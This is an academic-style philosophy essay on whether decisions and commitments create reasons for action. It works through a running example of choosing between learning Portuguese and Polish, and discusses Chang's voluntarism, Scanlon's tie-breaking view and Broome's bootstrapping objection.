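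*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* raises this problem with a choice about how to spend an afternoon. White could visit his friend Gilly, who lives north of the river, or go south to a Van Gogh exhibition. Both would be worthwhile, but he has time for only one. Once he has decided on the exhibition, crossing the river would be a waste of energy, even though seeing Gilly would still be good and would still require crossing it. White concludes that we often can't tell whether someone has a reason to take a step without knowing what she intends, although he denies that intentions create reasons.

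### What the decision changes

Suppose that learning either language would be worth 10 to Mara and that the money and effort required for either course would subtract 2, so each option is worth 8 overall. If she chooses Portuguese and attends for some weeks, the money and effort still required will subtract only 1, so finishing the course will be worth 9. Starting Polish will still be worth 8.

| Mara's situation | Portuguese | Polish |
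| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday, before she decides | 8 | 8 |
| Monday, after deciding but before studying | 8 | 8 |
| Some weeks into the Portuguese course | 9 | 8 |

Her studying accounts for the whole extra point. If she had attended the same classes to keep a friend company, without deciding which language to learn, finishing Portuguese would also be worth 9. If she had decided on Portuguese and then missed every class, finishing it would still be worth 8. People easily credit the decision with the extra point because they usually study a language only after deciding to.

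If the decision itself gives Mara a reason, it adds some amount *r* to the value of Portuguese on Monday, making it worth 8 + *r*. Suppose the Polish teacher offers a discount that lowers the cost from 2 to 1.5, which makes Polish worth 8.5. If *r* is 0.2, Mara should switch to Polish. If *r* is 1, she should stay with Portuguese, even though she would get less out of it and has not yet done anything towards it. It is hard to believe that a decision she made in one evening could matter that much. So if her decision gives her a reason, it is probably a very weak one, or one that counts only when her other reasons are evenly balanced.

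### The book she won't read

None of this explains what is wrong with buying the Polish grammar. The obvious explanation, which is predictive like Raz's, is that Mara won't read it now that she has chosen Portuguese.

White discusses accounts of this kind by Niko Kolodny and John Brunero. According to Kolodny's principle, a reason to achieve an end is also a reason to take any step that has some chance of helping to achieve it. The strength of the reason for the step depends on the strength of the reason for the end and on how likely the step is to help. Mara probably won't go on to learn Polish, so on this principle she has little or no reason to buy the book.

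White objects that this would let people strengthen their reasons for pursuing an end just by choosing it. Suppose learning Polish would be worth 4 overall and learning Portuguese 8, but Mara chooses Polish. Because she is stubborn, she has a 90 per cent chance of learning Polish if she buys the Polish grammar, but only a 10 per cent chance of learning Portuguese if she buys the Portuguese one. If we simply multiply value by probability, her reason to buy the Polish book has a strength of 3.6 and her reason to buy the Portuguese book has a strength of 0.8. White thinks that someone who has to choose between two ends should have more reason to take the means to the better one, whichever she chooses.

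These figures would be right for a friend buying Mara a birthday present. He should get her the Polish grammar, since she would probably leave the other on the shelf. But Mara can change her mind, and her stubbornness doesn't excuse her from considering whether she should. White's objection therefore seems right about the choice between languages, but less convincing about the choice between books once the choice of language is closed.

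White's own solution is to specify more exactly what the reason supports. That it would be nice to see Gilly is a reason to walk north in order to see her, not just to walk north. He compares this with a meeting at nine, which gives you a reason to reach the office a few minutes before nine. Doing so also means arriving before noon, but turning up at eleven would not satisfy the reason. Similarly, Mara has a reason to buy the Polish grammar in order to learn Polish. If she is going to learn Portuguese, she would not be buying it for that purpose, and the reason does not support buying it for any other.

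The same idea explains why some excuses fail. Suppose someone has strong moral reasons to join a protest and equally good reasons to visit his mother in hospital, and he can't do both. He skips the protest and stays home watching reruns of *Seinfeld*. He can't defend himself by saying that the protest would have prevented him from seeing his mother. According to White, this is because her illness gave him a reason to skip the protest in order to visit her.

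One objection comes from a debate about whether intentions affect what is morally permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a doctor who can relieve a dying patient's pain only with a lethal dose of a drug, which the patient wants. Thomson thinks it would be absurd if the doctor's secret wish for revenge made it wrong to give the drug. By analogy, Mara's purpose might show whether she is reasoning well without affecting what she has reason to buy. However, the drug relieves the patient's pain whatever the doctor intends, whereas the grammar book can't teach Mara Polish if she doesn't read it. This difference weakens the analogy, but it also suggests that the only trouble with the book is that Mara won't read it, which is the predictive account's explanation.

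On both accounts, Mara's decision helps determine which book she should buy, but gives her no reason to prefer Portuguese. If she reconsiders on Monday, the two languages are still worth 8 each. Chang thinks the will can do more.

### Given and created reasons

Chang distinguishes three accounts of the source of reasons. Externalists, among whom she includes Dancy, Raz and Scanlon, think that some facts simply count in favour of actions, and that nothing in us gives them this status. Internalists trace reasons to desires and dispositions, which we mostly find in ourselves. Voluntarists trace them to something we do. Proponents of all three usually assume that every reason has the same kind of source. Chang rejects this and thinks we are given some reasons and create others.

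In Chang's simplest example, you take a harp's sweet tones to be a reason to play it. She thinks that, in suitable conditions, taking them to be a reason makes them one. The reason is a fact about the harp's sound, but your act of will makes that fact a reason for you.

So Mara may not create a reason just by deciding on Portuguese. Chang (2020) says in a footnote to *Do We Have Normative Powers* that the problems with thinking that intentions generate reasons are insurmountable. To create a reason, Mara would have to will that some fact about Portuguese count in its favour, such as how it sounds or that her brother's in-laws speak it. If she tossed a coin and formed an intention to follow the result, she would have made a decision without creating any reason.

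Chang holds that we can create reasons by willing only when our given reasons have run out, either because they justify any of several options or because they justify none. A common objection to voluntarism is that it would let a Mafioso give himself a reason to kill his enemies by willing their deaths. On Chang's view he can't do this if his given reasons already settle that he should not kill them.

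Mara's given reasons may not have run out in the way Chang has in mind. In another footnote, Chang says that they must be "on a par" if created reasons are to have a role. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) explains that options are on a par when they are comparable and neither is better, yet they are not equally good. One sign of this is that slightly improving one option does not make it better than the other. If careers in philosophy and the circus are on a par, an extra fifty pounds a year for trapeze artists need not settle which to choose, as it would if the two careers were exactly equal.

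Mara's case as described does not meet this condition, because her options are worth exactly 8 each. This is inconvenient, since a slight extra reason would be easiest to detect in an exact tie. But we can drop the numbers. Perhaps talking to living relatives and reading a dead relative's letters are good in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equal either. A small discount on the Polish course would then leave the choice open. If Mara had committed herself to Portuguese, Chang could say that she still had most reason to learn it after the discount.

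This fits how people behave, since someone committed to Portuguese will not usually reconsider because of a small discount. But if the options are on a par, someone who had merely picked Portuguese could also ignore the discount without making a mistake. Chang's view further implies that a committed Mara would be going against the balance of her reasons if she took the Polish course.

### Two puzzles about choice

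Chang supports her view with a puzzle about deliberation. Suppose you are choosing whether to become a philosopher or a trapeze artist. You have imagined both careers vividly, taken advice and considered every reason several times, and you are practically certain that your reasons have run out. You could just pick one, but that seems wrong for such an important choice. It seems better to keep thinking, and you might even conclude that you have most reason to choose one of them.

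But it is hard to see what more thinking could achieve. You could look for a mistake in your earlier deliberation, but Chang rules this out by supposing that you are certain enough for practical purposes. If you are practically certain that you turned off the lights, it is irrational to go back and check. Her solution is that you can now create a reason instead of having to discover one.

The puzzle depends on whether you could be so certain and still be right to keep thinking. People who hesitate over a career usually suspect that they have missed something, or hope to find out how they will feel about each option after living with the idea for a while. If neither explanation applies, it is less clear that more thinking is appropriate. Someone might still feel uneasy about picking a career as she would pick a can of soup, but her unease may come from how much depends on the choice, so it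 doesn't show that there is a further reason for her to find or make.

Chang's second puzzle is about what kind of people we become. One person makes herself into someone who has most reason to spend her weekends at wild parties, and another into someone who has most reason to read quietly at home. If rational people only follow the reasons they are given, it is hard to see how either could have made herself this way. On Chang's view, people can shape their reasons, and so their rational selves, when the given reasons don't settle what to do.

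This idea is attractive, but a value-based philosopher can explain much of what we see without it. Someone who picks parties over books will make friends who go to parties, get better at talking to strangers and perhaps lose the habit of reading. After a few years she may have most reason to go out on Saturday, because she will have a better time. Her actions helped make this true, just as Mara makes Portuguese more worth finishing by studying it. If she had resolved one evening to be a party-goer and then stayed at home, she probably wouldn't have more reason to go to parties.

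### Committed love

Chang's most detailed example is about the special reasons of committed love. Harry wants to see a Broadway show but is fifty dollars short of the ticket price. You may have a reason to give him the money if he is your lover, but not if he is only your barista. In her view, this is because when you commit yourself to someone, you will his interests to be reasons for you.

Reasons need not compel anyone to make a commitment. If you and Harry have been together on and off for several years, it may be rational to commit yourself to him and equally rational not to. Your commitment also can't just be a belief that Harry is wonderful, because other people could form the same belief from the same evidence without being committed to him.

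Chang uses the plot of a typical Hollywood romance to distinguish committing oneself from promising. Jack is a bachelor who can't sustain a relationship, and Jill won't commit herself to him until he commits himself to her. She wants him to resolve that she is "the one", and he eventually does. If he promised to love and cherish her without having resolved this, he would be just as obliged to keep his promise, but Chang thinks it would ring hollow.

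Jill seems to want more than a promise, but it isn't obvious that she wants an act of will. She might be just as happy to learn that Jack had come to love her without ever resolving to. Chang allows that a commitment can be unconscious. After living with Harry for a few years, you may find that your plans increasingly involve him and that you would give him a kidney. It is then hard to tell whether you willed something without noticing or came to care about him. If your love and your shared history are enough to explain why you should help him, we don't need a power of the will to explain it as well.

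Other close relationships also give people reasons that don't depend on a commitment. A father who has never committed himself to his child still has a special reason to pay for her medicine. Chang can call this a given reason, since her view needs only some of the special reasons in close relationships to come from the will. The best evidence for her view would come from comparing two couples with the same history and affection, only one of which had made a commitment. Many people would say the committed partners had stronger reasons to help each other, although they may be imagining that the commitment has already changed how the couple live.

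The love example also makes Chang's condition harder to interpret. Suppose that without any commitment you would have more reason to keep your kidney than to give it to Harry. If you can have a created reason only when your given reasons fail to settle the choice you now face, your commitment gives you no reason to donate. Perhaps your given reasons only need to have left open whether to commit yourself, and your commitment could later give you more reason to donate than to keep the kidney. This reading makes more sense of what people do for those they love, but it also gives the will more power, because a reason created in one choice could outweigh given reasons in another.

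### Triggers and sources

Commitments might affect our reasons only by triggering reasons under an existing norm, as promises do on a familiar account. If Mara promises to wash her brother's car, she has a reason to wash it because people already have reason to keep their promises.

In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang considers whether the norms of a practice, more general principles, human interests or values could explain our power to create reasons, and she thinks that none of them can. Her distinction between triggers and sources suggests why. If a principle required people to carry out their commitments, Mara's will would only trigger her reason by meeting the principle's condition, and the principle would be the source. Her will would have the same limited role if the source were a norm or a value.

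A different problem is that having an interest in a power doesn't show that we have the power. It would probably be good for people to be able to create reasons, since this would give them more control over their lives, but it would also be good for them to be able to fly. The interest can still explain why we would welcome the power to create reasons, and perhaps why we should set up practices that imitate it.

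Chang (2013), in *Grounding practical normativity*, treats the source of a reason as a metaphysical question that principles about when people have reasons do not answer. Chang (2021), in *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, uses metaphysical grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another, to make sense of how the will could be a source of reasons.

A critic could reply that Chang has only introduced another principle, namely that whatever a person wills to be a reason in the right conditions is a reason. Chang can answer that a true generalisation need not be part of what makes its instances true. A glass is fragile because of its structure. All glasses with that structure are fragile, but this generalisation isn't part of what makes the glass fragile. Similarly, it might be true that people can create reasons by willing them without this general truth being the source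 of those reasons.

This shows only that the will could be a source of reasons, not that it is one. For Mara's choice, it hardly matters which account is right, because on either one, committing to Portuguese gives her an additional reason to learn it. It matters more to philosophers like Raz, who already thinks goals can activate conditional reasons. He could accept that commitments affect our reasons and still trace all those reasons to what is worthwhile. To rule this out, Chang needs to show that commitment gives people a freedom that no conditional reason could give.

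### Whether a commitment binds

If an act of will can make Harry's needs reasons for you, it seems another could stop them from being reasons. Suppose you are committed to him and he asks for one of your kidneys. You would rather keep it, so you withdraw your commitment and no longer have the special reason to donate. A commitment you can cancel whenever it becomes inconvenient doesn't seem to bind you.

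One response is that commitment is a way of making yourself accountable, so when you commit to a project, you acquire an obligation to yourself to pursue it. Obligations seem harder to dismiss than reasons, but the person we owe something to can usually release us, and here that person is you. Chang mentions Connie Rosati's point that breaking a promise to yourself to stop smoking differs from changing your mind about holding yourself to it. This distinction helps explain what is wrong with sneaking a cigarette while the promise stands, but not why you shouldn't release yourself from it first.

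Chang could also deny that commitments have to bind people in this way. Her account is about reasons, and you can have a reason for as long as you are committed, even if you are free to withdraw. You may also have given reasons not to withdraw, for instance because Harry has come to depend on you, but these come from his dependence and not from your will. If commitments bind us beyond such reasons, Chang's account needs something more to explain how.

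Jason Kay denies that commitments add reasons at all. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, his paper "The Normative Insignificance of the Will" begins with a committed gardener. The gardener's commitment makes some practical difference, and on the standard view, the difference is that he has a further reason to garden. Kay argues that we should give up this view, along with the psychological story on which the will can change our reasons.

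In the gardener example, as in most cases, the commitment comes with other things that can give reasons. A committed gardener has probably planted things that will die if he neglects them, learned which ones grow best in shade and come to enjoy working outside. All of these can give him reasons to garden, and a philosopher who holds a value-based view of reasons can accept them. If he committed himself only last night and has never gardened, he has none of these reasons yet, and it is much less obvious that he has more reason to garden than someone who has made no commitment but for whom gardening would be just as worthwhile.

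### Breaking ties

Scanlon gives decisions a more modest role. He thinks a decision can break the tie when someone has equally good reasons for two options. He does not need Chang's idea that we make facts into reasons by willing it. On his view, when Mara chooses Portuguese, she may have a reason to continue with it rather than Polish, but her choice could not have given her that reason if Polish had been clearly better.

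If Mara's decision breaks a tie by adding a small *r*, it could also outweigh a small enough advantage on the other side, such as a discount that makes Polish worth 8.01, so it does more than break ties. If her decision counts only when the options are exactly equal, even the smallest discount removes its effect. It would be strange for a consideration to have some weight when the options are worth 8 and 8 but none when they are worth 8 and 8.01, unless the tie is part of what makes it a reason.

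The tie-breaking view also has a problem with changes of mind. Suppose Mara's decision breaks the tie in favour of Portuguese, so on Monday she ought to learn Portuguese. If she then decides on Polish instead, her new decision breaks the tie the other way. Perhaps she shouldn't have made it, but once she has, she ought to learn Polish. Brunero argues that the tie-breaking view inherits a problem from the stronger view that intentions generally give reasons.

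Tanyi's idea that a higher reason can let an attraction break ties suggests another way to understand Scanlon's claim. It may be worthwhile for Mara to settle on a language and stop deliberating, and deciding is a good way to do that. But a coin toss or her brother's advice might settle the matter just as well. Her reason to let something settle it doesn't depend on her having decided.

### Practical identity

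Christine Korsgaard gives the will a larger role than Chang or Scanlon does. *Kantians Desire* (2025) quotes a passage from her 1996 book *The Sources of Normativity* in which she describes having a powerful impulse to act. When she attends to the impulse, it no longer dominates her, and she has to ask whether to act on it. She thinks a reflective mind cannot settle for desire as such and needs a reason.

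According to Korsgaard, this reason comes from a person's practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as being someone's friend, a teacher or a member of a religion. Someone who values herself as a teacher will find that some actions are called for and that others would betray who she is. People can give up many of these identities, but Korsgaard thinks they can't consistently stop valuing themselves as human beings, because they have to value their humanity to have reasons at all.

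This theory makes good sense of lives built around something, but it is less helpful with Mara's choice. Deciding one evening to take a course doesn't make her see herself as a Portuguese speaker. She may already see herself as the person who keeps the family together, which favours Portuguese, but also as the one who preserves its history, which favours Polish. If she values both roles equally, her practical identity doesn't break the tie.

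A role also often seems to give someone reasons whether or not she values herself as someone in that role. A doctor who has lost all interest in medicine still has a reason to treat the patient in front of her. Korsgaard can trace this reason to the doctor's humanity, which the doctor can't disown. But the more obvious explanation is that the patient is ill and needs help, and the doctor can give it.

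Chang sees Korsgaard's approach as too ambitious. Kantians like Korsgaard usually try to derive all practical reasons from what a rational agent must will. Chang claims that only some reasons come from the will, and that these come from what a person is free to will or not. On her view, Mara could make herself someone who has most reason to learn Portuguese, but she would not have been irrational to do the opposite.

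### Picking and staying coherent

We can explain Mara's choice more simply without created reasons. On Sunday she has sufficient reason to learn either language, so she picks one. After that, it would be incoherent to keep her intention but refuse to take the steps it requires, and wasteful to reconsider every day. So far, we don't need to assume that her decision adds to her reasons for learning Portuguese.

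The account has to explain why people often pick what appeals to them instead of tossing a coin. In *When Reasons Run Out*, the philosopher Kay considers Ann, who must choose between two flavors of ice cream. She likes vanilla and detests chocolate, though neither is better apart from her attitudes. It seems sensible for Ann to choose vanilla, and a common explanation is that she will enjoy it more. Kay thinks this can't explain every such choice. When someone has to relieve one of two equally painful headaches, or choose between equally deserving job candidates, Kay thinks it still seems to matter if one option appeals to the person choosing.

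The job example is not very convincing. An employer who finds one candidate more appealing might do better to toss a coin, since her feelings could reflect a bias. But Kay is right that people can prefer one of two options they would enjoy equally, and that it seems reasonable to choose the one they prefer.

Kay first suggests treating such a preference as if it were a reason, even though it isn't one. When our reasons don't settle what to do, we need some way to avoid deliberating endlessly. We can take the newest flavour, the one furthest to the left, or the one we feel like having. Any of these policies is better than being unable to choose. Kay doesn't think this goes far enough, because liking a flavour is an attitude in its favour, whereas its being on the left is not. Someone who always chose whatever repelled her would also avoid getting stuck, but her policy would seem perverse.

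He therefore prefers to say that rationality permits people to choose what they favour when they can't decide on the basis of what they have most reason to do. This permission adds nothing to the case for either option. If Mara feels like learning Portuguese, she may choose it without any other motive, but choosing Polish wouldn't go against the balance of her reasons.

Kay's proposal is about preferences, but it combines easily with the simpler account of decisions. Mara may pick Portuguese because she feels like it, and she should then either take the means to learning it or change her mind. On this account, she makes no mistake if she drops Portuguese for Polish on Monday morning, before she has spent anything or told anyone. This seems right when we imagine her shrugging and signing up for the Polish course.

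Chang's account is less convincing when applied to love. If a woman equally drawn to two people chose one by tossing a coin and switched to the other the next morning, she would seem not to have understood what commitment is. But the account may not give grounds for criticizing this switch either, because when she gives up her first commitment, she also gives up the reasons it created. It clearly gives grounds for criticism only if she acts against a commitment she still has, and then her attitudes and actions already fail to fit together.

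## Whether a reason can be made by adopting a goal

If Mara's decision on Sunday night gave her a reason to learn Portuguese, she got that reason just by making up her mind. Many philosophers doubt that anyone can get a reason so easily. Broome calls their complaint the bootstrapping objection, in honour of Michael Bratman, who raised it in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Later critics usually quote Broome's version, from *Are Intentions Reasons?*, first published in 2001.

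Broome starts with an act that someone has no reason to do or to avoid. Suppose Mara is going to walk round a pond in her lunch hour, and it makes no difference which way she goes. She decides to go clockwise. Broome's argument applies to her as follows.

1. Before she decides, Mara has no reason for or against going clockwise.
2. She decides to go clockwise, so she now intends to.
3. If intentions are reasons, she now has a reason to go clockwise.
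4. She has no reason not to, so the balance of her reasons favours going clockwise.
5. Therefore, she ought to go clockwise.
6. But it is implausible that she could make this true just by deciding.

Broome blames the assumption that intentions are reasons. The move to step 5 also depends on the assumption that, when nothing opposes it, even a very slight reason settles what someone ought to do. Someone who thought that decisions give only enticing reasons, of the kind Dancy later described, could accept step 4 without accepting step 5.

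Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, argues that every version of the objection fails, and he is not convinced even by step 6. If someone has decided to turn left, it seems natural to tell her to turn left. He thinks we hesitate to say this only because she could still reconsider, and at some point reconsidering will itself look irrational. He is right about repeated reconsidering, since Mara will waste her lunch hour if she keeps stopping at the water's edge to choose again. But if she just sets off anticlockwise on a whim, she has wasted nothing, and it is hard to believe that she ought to have gone the other way.

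Philosophers have used the word "bootstrapping" for at least three objections: that a decision would create a reason from nothing, that it would make a bad plan permissible, and that it would change which option the reasons favor when it shouldn't. An answer to one may not answer the others.

### A reason from nothing

Broome questions bootstrapping by asking how you could create a reason for yourself "out of nothing". Piller replies that forming an intention does not determine what counts in favour of what. No one made it true that people have reason to avoid drinking poison, for example, but people constantly create things to which such truths apply, as when they pour poison into a glass. Similarly, if intentions are reasons, Mara has only formed an intention to which that truth applies.

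Matthew Noah Smith, another critic of the objection, makes a similar point about love. If you love someone, you have a reason to treat him differently from other people, even if he isn't the best candidate for your love, and you lose this reason if you stop loving him. So states of mind can affect people's reasons, and Smith thinks the objector has to explain why intentions are different. But he traces the lover's reasons to the value of loving someone, and it is much less clear what is valuable about intending to walk clockwise.

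Broome has a related argument about beliefs. If your beliefs gave you reasons to believe whatever follows from them, every belief would be a reason for itself, because every proposition follows from itself. Piller answers with a formula from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It gives your new confidence that there is a fire (F) after you become more confident that there is smoke (S):

new P(F) = old P(F given S) × new P(S) + old P(F given not-S) × new P(not-S)

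If smoke makes fire more likely, becoming more confident of smoke raises your confidence in fire. But if the same proposition, p, replaces both smoke and fire, the two conditional probabilities are 1 and 0, and the updating formula reduces to new P(p) = new P(p). Piller concludes that no belief can raise its own probability, so no belief is a reason for itself. This seems a good answer about beliefs, but it does not help with intentions, where the worry is that intending to go to Paris would support going there, not that the intention would support itself.

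Piller's distinction supports the idea that decisions trigger reasons because of a truth that already holds. Chang makes the stronger claim that the will can be the source of a reason. But her opponents also think that explanations come to an end, with facts such as pain that simply count for or against things. If that is acceptable, an explanation that ends with the will is not especially mysterious. The objection to Chang's view therefore has to rest on what decisions would imply about how people ought to act.

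### A bad plan made permissible

According to *On the Normativity of Intentions*, most philosophers illustrate the objection with evil intentions. A man intends to poison his rich uncle for the inheritance. If intentions are reasons, his intention gives him a new reason to poison his uncle. This sounds outrageous, but having some reason to do it is different from being permitted to act on that reason.

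Suppose the case against Mara's revenge exceeds the case for it by 5, and deciding on a plan adds 1 to the case for it. The table compares her plan with others that have less against them.

| Case against exceeds case for by | Balance after deciding | What the person ought to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (Mara's revenge) | 4 against | Drop the plan, as before |
| 1 | Level | Either |
| 0.4 | 0.6 in favour | Carry out the plan |
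| 0 | 1 in favour | Carry out the plan |

Mara's decision makes no difference to whether she ought to snub her colleague. A decision worth 1 makes a bad plan the right one only if the gap is less than 1, and produces a tie if the gap is exactly 1. So someone who thinks that intentions are reasons can deny that planning a murder makes it permissible, and has to accept only that the nephew has a tiny reason, which the reasons against murder overwhelm. Schroeder argued, using the example of eating one's car, that our feeling that there is no reason is a poor guide when the reason would be so weak. The same applies if we find it hard to believe that the nephew has any reason, so the evil examples are weaker evidence against the view than their popularity suggests.

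The objection needs examples in which little is at stake. Cullity (2008) constructs one in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*. A doctor convincingly tells him that a drug will cure him, when in fact it will kill him. He falsely concludes that he has a decisive reason to take it, and decides to take it. If his decision gives him a reason of strength *s*, the danger of death still easily outweighs it. But suppose the drug causes only pain, or only discomfort, or only mild irritation. Eventually the reason against taking it is weaker than *s*. His false belief that he ought to take the drug then leads him to decide to take it, and his decision makes the belief true.

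An example from *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* makes it difficult to avoid this by claiming that an intention gives reasons only for the means, and not for what the person intends. White imagines deciding to rotate the square tiles in his bathroom by 90 degrees, although they would look and work exactly as they do now. He would have to tear them up, turn them and fix them down again. Taking these steps would achieve his end, so if his decision gave him a reason for each step, he would have a reason to do the whole pointless job.

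### A balance tipped

Broome's main example is a trip to Paris. Suppose the reasons against going slightly outweigh the reasons for it, but you miscalculate and decide to go. You discover your mistake before you have invested anything in the trip. Broome thinks you should simply change your mind. But if intentions were reasons, your decision would give you a reason to go, and it might even be strong enough to settle the matter. For instance, if the reasons against going were ahead by 0.4 and your decision added 1 to the reasons for going, your miscalculation would have made going to Paris what you ought to do.

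This is odd, Cullity argues, because in a case like Broome's the reasons for deciding to go are the same as the reasons for going. Your decision was the wrong response to those reasons, and it is hard to see how it could become a further reason to go. Cullity thinks the same problem arises when you decide correctly, since reaching the right answer doesn't add a reason for it. White similarly argues that an intention should result from deliberation, not be an input to it. If it were an input, you would have to know which option you intended to take before you could compare your options.

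This is most convincing when someone reconsiders a decision. On Sunday afternoon Mara had not yet formed an intention that she could count as a reason, so she could compare the languages without difficulty. If she reconsiders on Monday and counts her decision as a reason alongside her in-laws, she gives weight both to her reasons and to her earlier response to them. This is the double counting that Dancy objects to with desires.

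Piller questions the assumption that reasons for an action settle the reasons for intending it. You might have a reason to intend to go to Paris because you would enjoy telling people "See you in Paris!", even if you wouldn't much enjoy Paris. Brunero (2024), in *The Primacy of the Practical*, defends a version of the view that reasons for action explain reasons for intention, which he also finds in Dancy. Other philosophers think reasons for intention explain reasons for action. But Broome's example doesn't depend on who is right, because we can suppose that intending to go to Paris has no benefits of its own. Piller accepts that this is the natural way to read the example and agrees that, on that reading, you should not carry out your mistaken plan.

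### Excluding bad decisions

Piller denies that the Paris case shows anything about intentions in general. His principle is that if you put irrationality in, you won't get rationality out. He imagines believing, despite repeated rejections, that he is a better-than-average philosopher, and inferring that his luck will change. The inference may be impeccable, but it gives him no good grounds for optimism. In the same way, an irrational intention gives no reason to act, but a rational one still might.

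Smith replies similarly to Bratman's well-known version of the objection, which is about weakness of will. In it, I firmly judge that one end is better than another but, out of weakness, intend to pursue the worse one. If my intention were a reason, it could give me more reason to take the means to the worse end, even though I think I shouldn't be pursuing it. Smith agrees that such intentions give no reasons, but he thinks this is because they are weak-willed. He compares drawing conclusions about intentions in general from these cases to drawing conclusions about tubas from the noise made by one that has fallen down the stairs.

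Smith thinks philosophers recite the bootstrapping objection as dogma, without explaining why it should apply to decisions people make well. He also thinks a defender of intentions can agree with Broome about Paris, because discovering your mistake gives you a strong reason to reopen the question, which requires giving up your intention. He finds the objection weaker when the mistake is small. Suppose 51 per cent of the weight of your reasons is against going to France, but a slight error leads you to think 50.1 per cent is in favour, and you decide to go. Smith doesn't find it obvious that your decision leaves the balance of reasons unchanged.

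Cullity's drug example is a problem for both replies. The doctor was convincing, so the patient may have formed his belief and made his decision quite rationally. Yet it is hard to believe that his decision gives him a reason to take a drug that will only irritate him. Smith could count the false belief as a fault serious enough to reopen the question, but he leaves open whether blameless false beliefs require reopening it. Piller could exclude any intention that goes against the person's actual reasons, since he does not commit himself to an account of what makes an intention acceptable. But then a decision could never make it true that people ought to take a worse option. It could matter only where their reasons already permitted what they decided to do, which is close to the restricted role that Scanlon gives it.

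### Bratman's later position

Bratman, for whom Broome named the objection, has not always stood by it. Piller points out that in a 1981 article Bratman treated bootstrapping as a difficulty to contain. He accepted that even an irrationally formed intention could tip the balance and make it rational to take the means to an end that the person should not have intended. He called the opposite view a dogma, the same word Smith now uses for the objection.

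Since then, in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, Bratman has defended a more limited role for intentions. He argues that people who make plans normally have a reason to keep their intentions consistent and coherent, because they have a reason to govern their own lives. Brunero, in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, illustrates the idea with the example of his son, who intends to go for a bike ride and knows he has to finish his chores first, but doesn't intend to finish them. Bratman thinks there is no fact about where someone like this stands on the bike ride, and that a person needs a definite position to govern himself. So an existing intention can sometimes give a person a reason to do what it requires, because doing so would be part of governing his own life.

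This could bring back bootstrapping when someone can't give up an end, as in the version of Mara's case where she was stuck with her revenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes a ruler who can't change his intention to stay in power, or his belief that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. His reason to be coherent seems to become a reason to intend the murder. Bratman replies that someone who can't revise an end can't govern himself in that part of his life, and so has no reason of this kind to be coherent.

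Bratman sees two difficulties with this. First, the ruler is still irrational if he keeps his end and refuses the means, so Bratman has to accept that people sometimes have no reason to be rational. Second, the ruler may not realise that he can't give up his end. If he reflects carefully and then decides to have his rival killed, he seems to be governing himself, and so he again has the unwelcome reason.

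Brunero argues that Bratman's account gives people too few reasons in some cases, because some incoherent people still have a place where they stand. He argues that it gives too many in others, because some people who lack such a place are not making any mistake. His example is Sally, who is torn between a career in philosophy and a job in Silicon Valley that would let her give much more to charity. Bratman's account seems to imply that she has a strong reason not to be ambivalent, although she is responding sensibly to good reasons on both sides.

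Even if Bratman is right, Mara's decision gives her little reason to learn Portuguese. Governing her own life may give her a reason to buy the Portuguese grammar instead of intending to learn the language and doing nothing about it. But she would govern her life just as well if she gave up Portuguese on Monday and took up Polish wholeheartedly.

### What Cullity allows decisions to do

*On the Normativity of Intentions* defends the view that people often create reasons by intending things. It begins with a man who decides to phone a colleague the next day and then doesn't. Something has gone wrong, and the simplest explanation is that he gave himself a reason and ignored it. Cullity describes a case that counts against this explanation. Someone decides to go to a concert on Sunday, although he believes he has a decisive reason to stay at home and prepare for a meeting. Then he is too lazy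 to book a ticket. He is irrational both in deciding against his own judgment and in failing to carry out the decision, but even he doesn't think he had sufficient reason to go. So failing to carry out a decision can be irrational even when the decision gave no reason, as we would expect on the wide reading of coherence.

Cullity still thinks decisions can affect people's reasons, sometimes in ordinary ways. For example, if he is already in the supermarket queue when he notices that a better toothpaste costs five cents less, it may not be worth going back for it. His other two examples are less familiar.

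In one example, he has equally good reasons to take a holiday in Tasmania and in Melbourne, and a decisive reason not to go to both. He chooses Tasmania. If he is going to carry this out, he no longer has sufficient reason to go to Melbourne, because that would mean taking both holidays. When a friend offers him some spare maps, he has a reason to take the one of Tasmania but not the one of Melbourne. Cullity points out that the decision has taken away a sufficient reason without adding one. This explains well why he has a reason to take only the Tasmania map, but it doesn't count against changing his mind, because if he switches to Melbourne he will still take only one holiday.

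In the other, the members of a group have to act together but disagree about what to do. If they settle the matter by a fair procedure, fairness requires them to respect the result, so even a mistaken decision is a reason to do what they decided. But the decision is only part of the reason, because the fairness of the procedure explains why it counts. Cullity concludes that whenever people have a reason to do what they have decided, something more than the decision explains it.

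This also deals with one of Piller's examples. Two people equally deserve a benefit that only one can have, so you decide to toss a coin and give the benefit to the first person if it lands heads. You could just as well have assigned heads to the second. Once the coin lands heads, you have a strong reason to give the benefit to the first person, and Piller says that only your decision created that reason. But you have it because each person was entitled to a fair chance. If a stranger had assigned heads and tails for you, it would be just as unfair to ignore the result.

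### Ties again

Scanlon's tie-breaking view avoids the Paris case because it lets decisions count only when the reasons on each side are equally good. But Brunero argued in a 2007 paper, also called *Are Intentions Reasons?*, that the view still faces the problem. His *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection* offers a newer version of the objection. It is aimed both at philosophers who think intentions generally provide reasons, such as Schroeder and Korsgaard, and at those who think intentions provide reasons only in ties, among whom he includes Scanlon and Chang.

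The last row of the table shows why the view that decisions create reasons faces an objection even if it is limited to ties. On that view, the person may do either thing before she decides, but afterwards she ought to do the one she chose. Broome finds this implausible in the case of the walk round the pond. It seems even stranger when the decision rests on a mistake. Suppose Mara decides on Portuguese only because she has misread the price of the Polish course. She soon notices her error and sees that her reasons for the two languages are equally good. If decisions break ties, she now ought to learn Portuguese because she misread a price. It seems more natural to say that she can choose again.

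Smith has the opposite intuition about ties. He thinks that when someone's reasons are perfectly balanced, considering how to live and making a decision is an excellent way to settle the matter, and that her decision makes the chosen option the one she ought to take. This is appealing for a thoughtful decision about a career, but much less so for Mara at the pond. Since the reasons are tied in both cases, a tie-breaking view would have to explain why the quality or importance of the decision matters.

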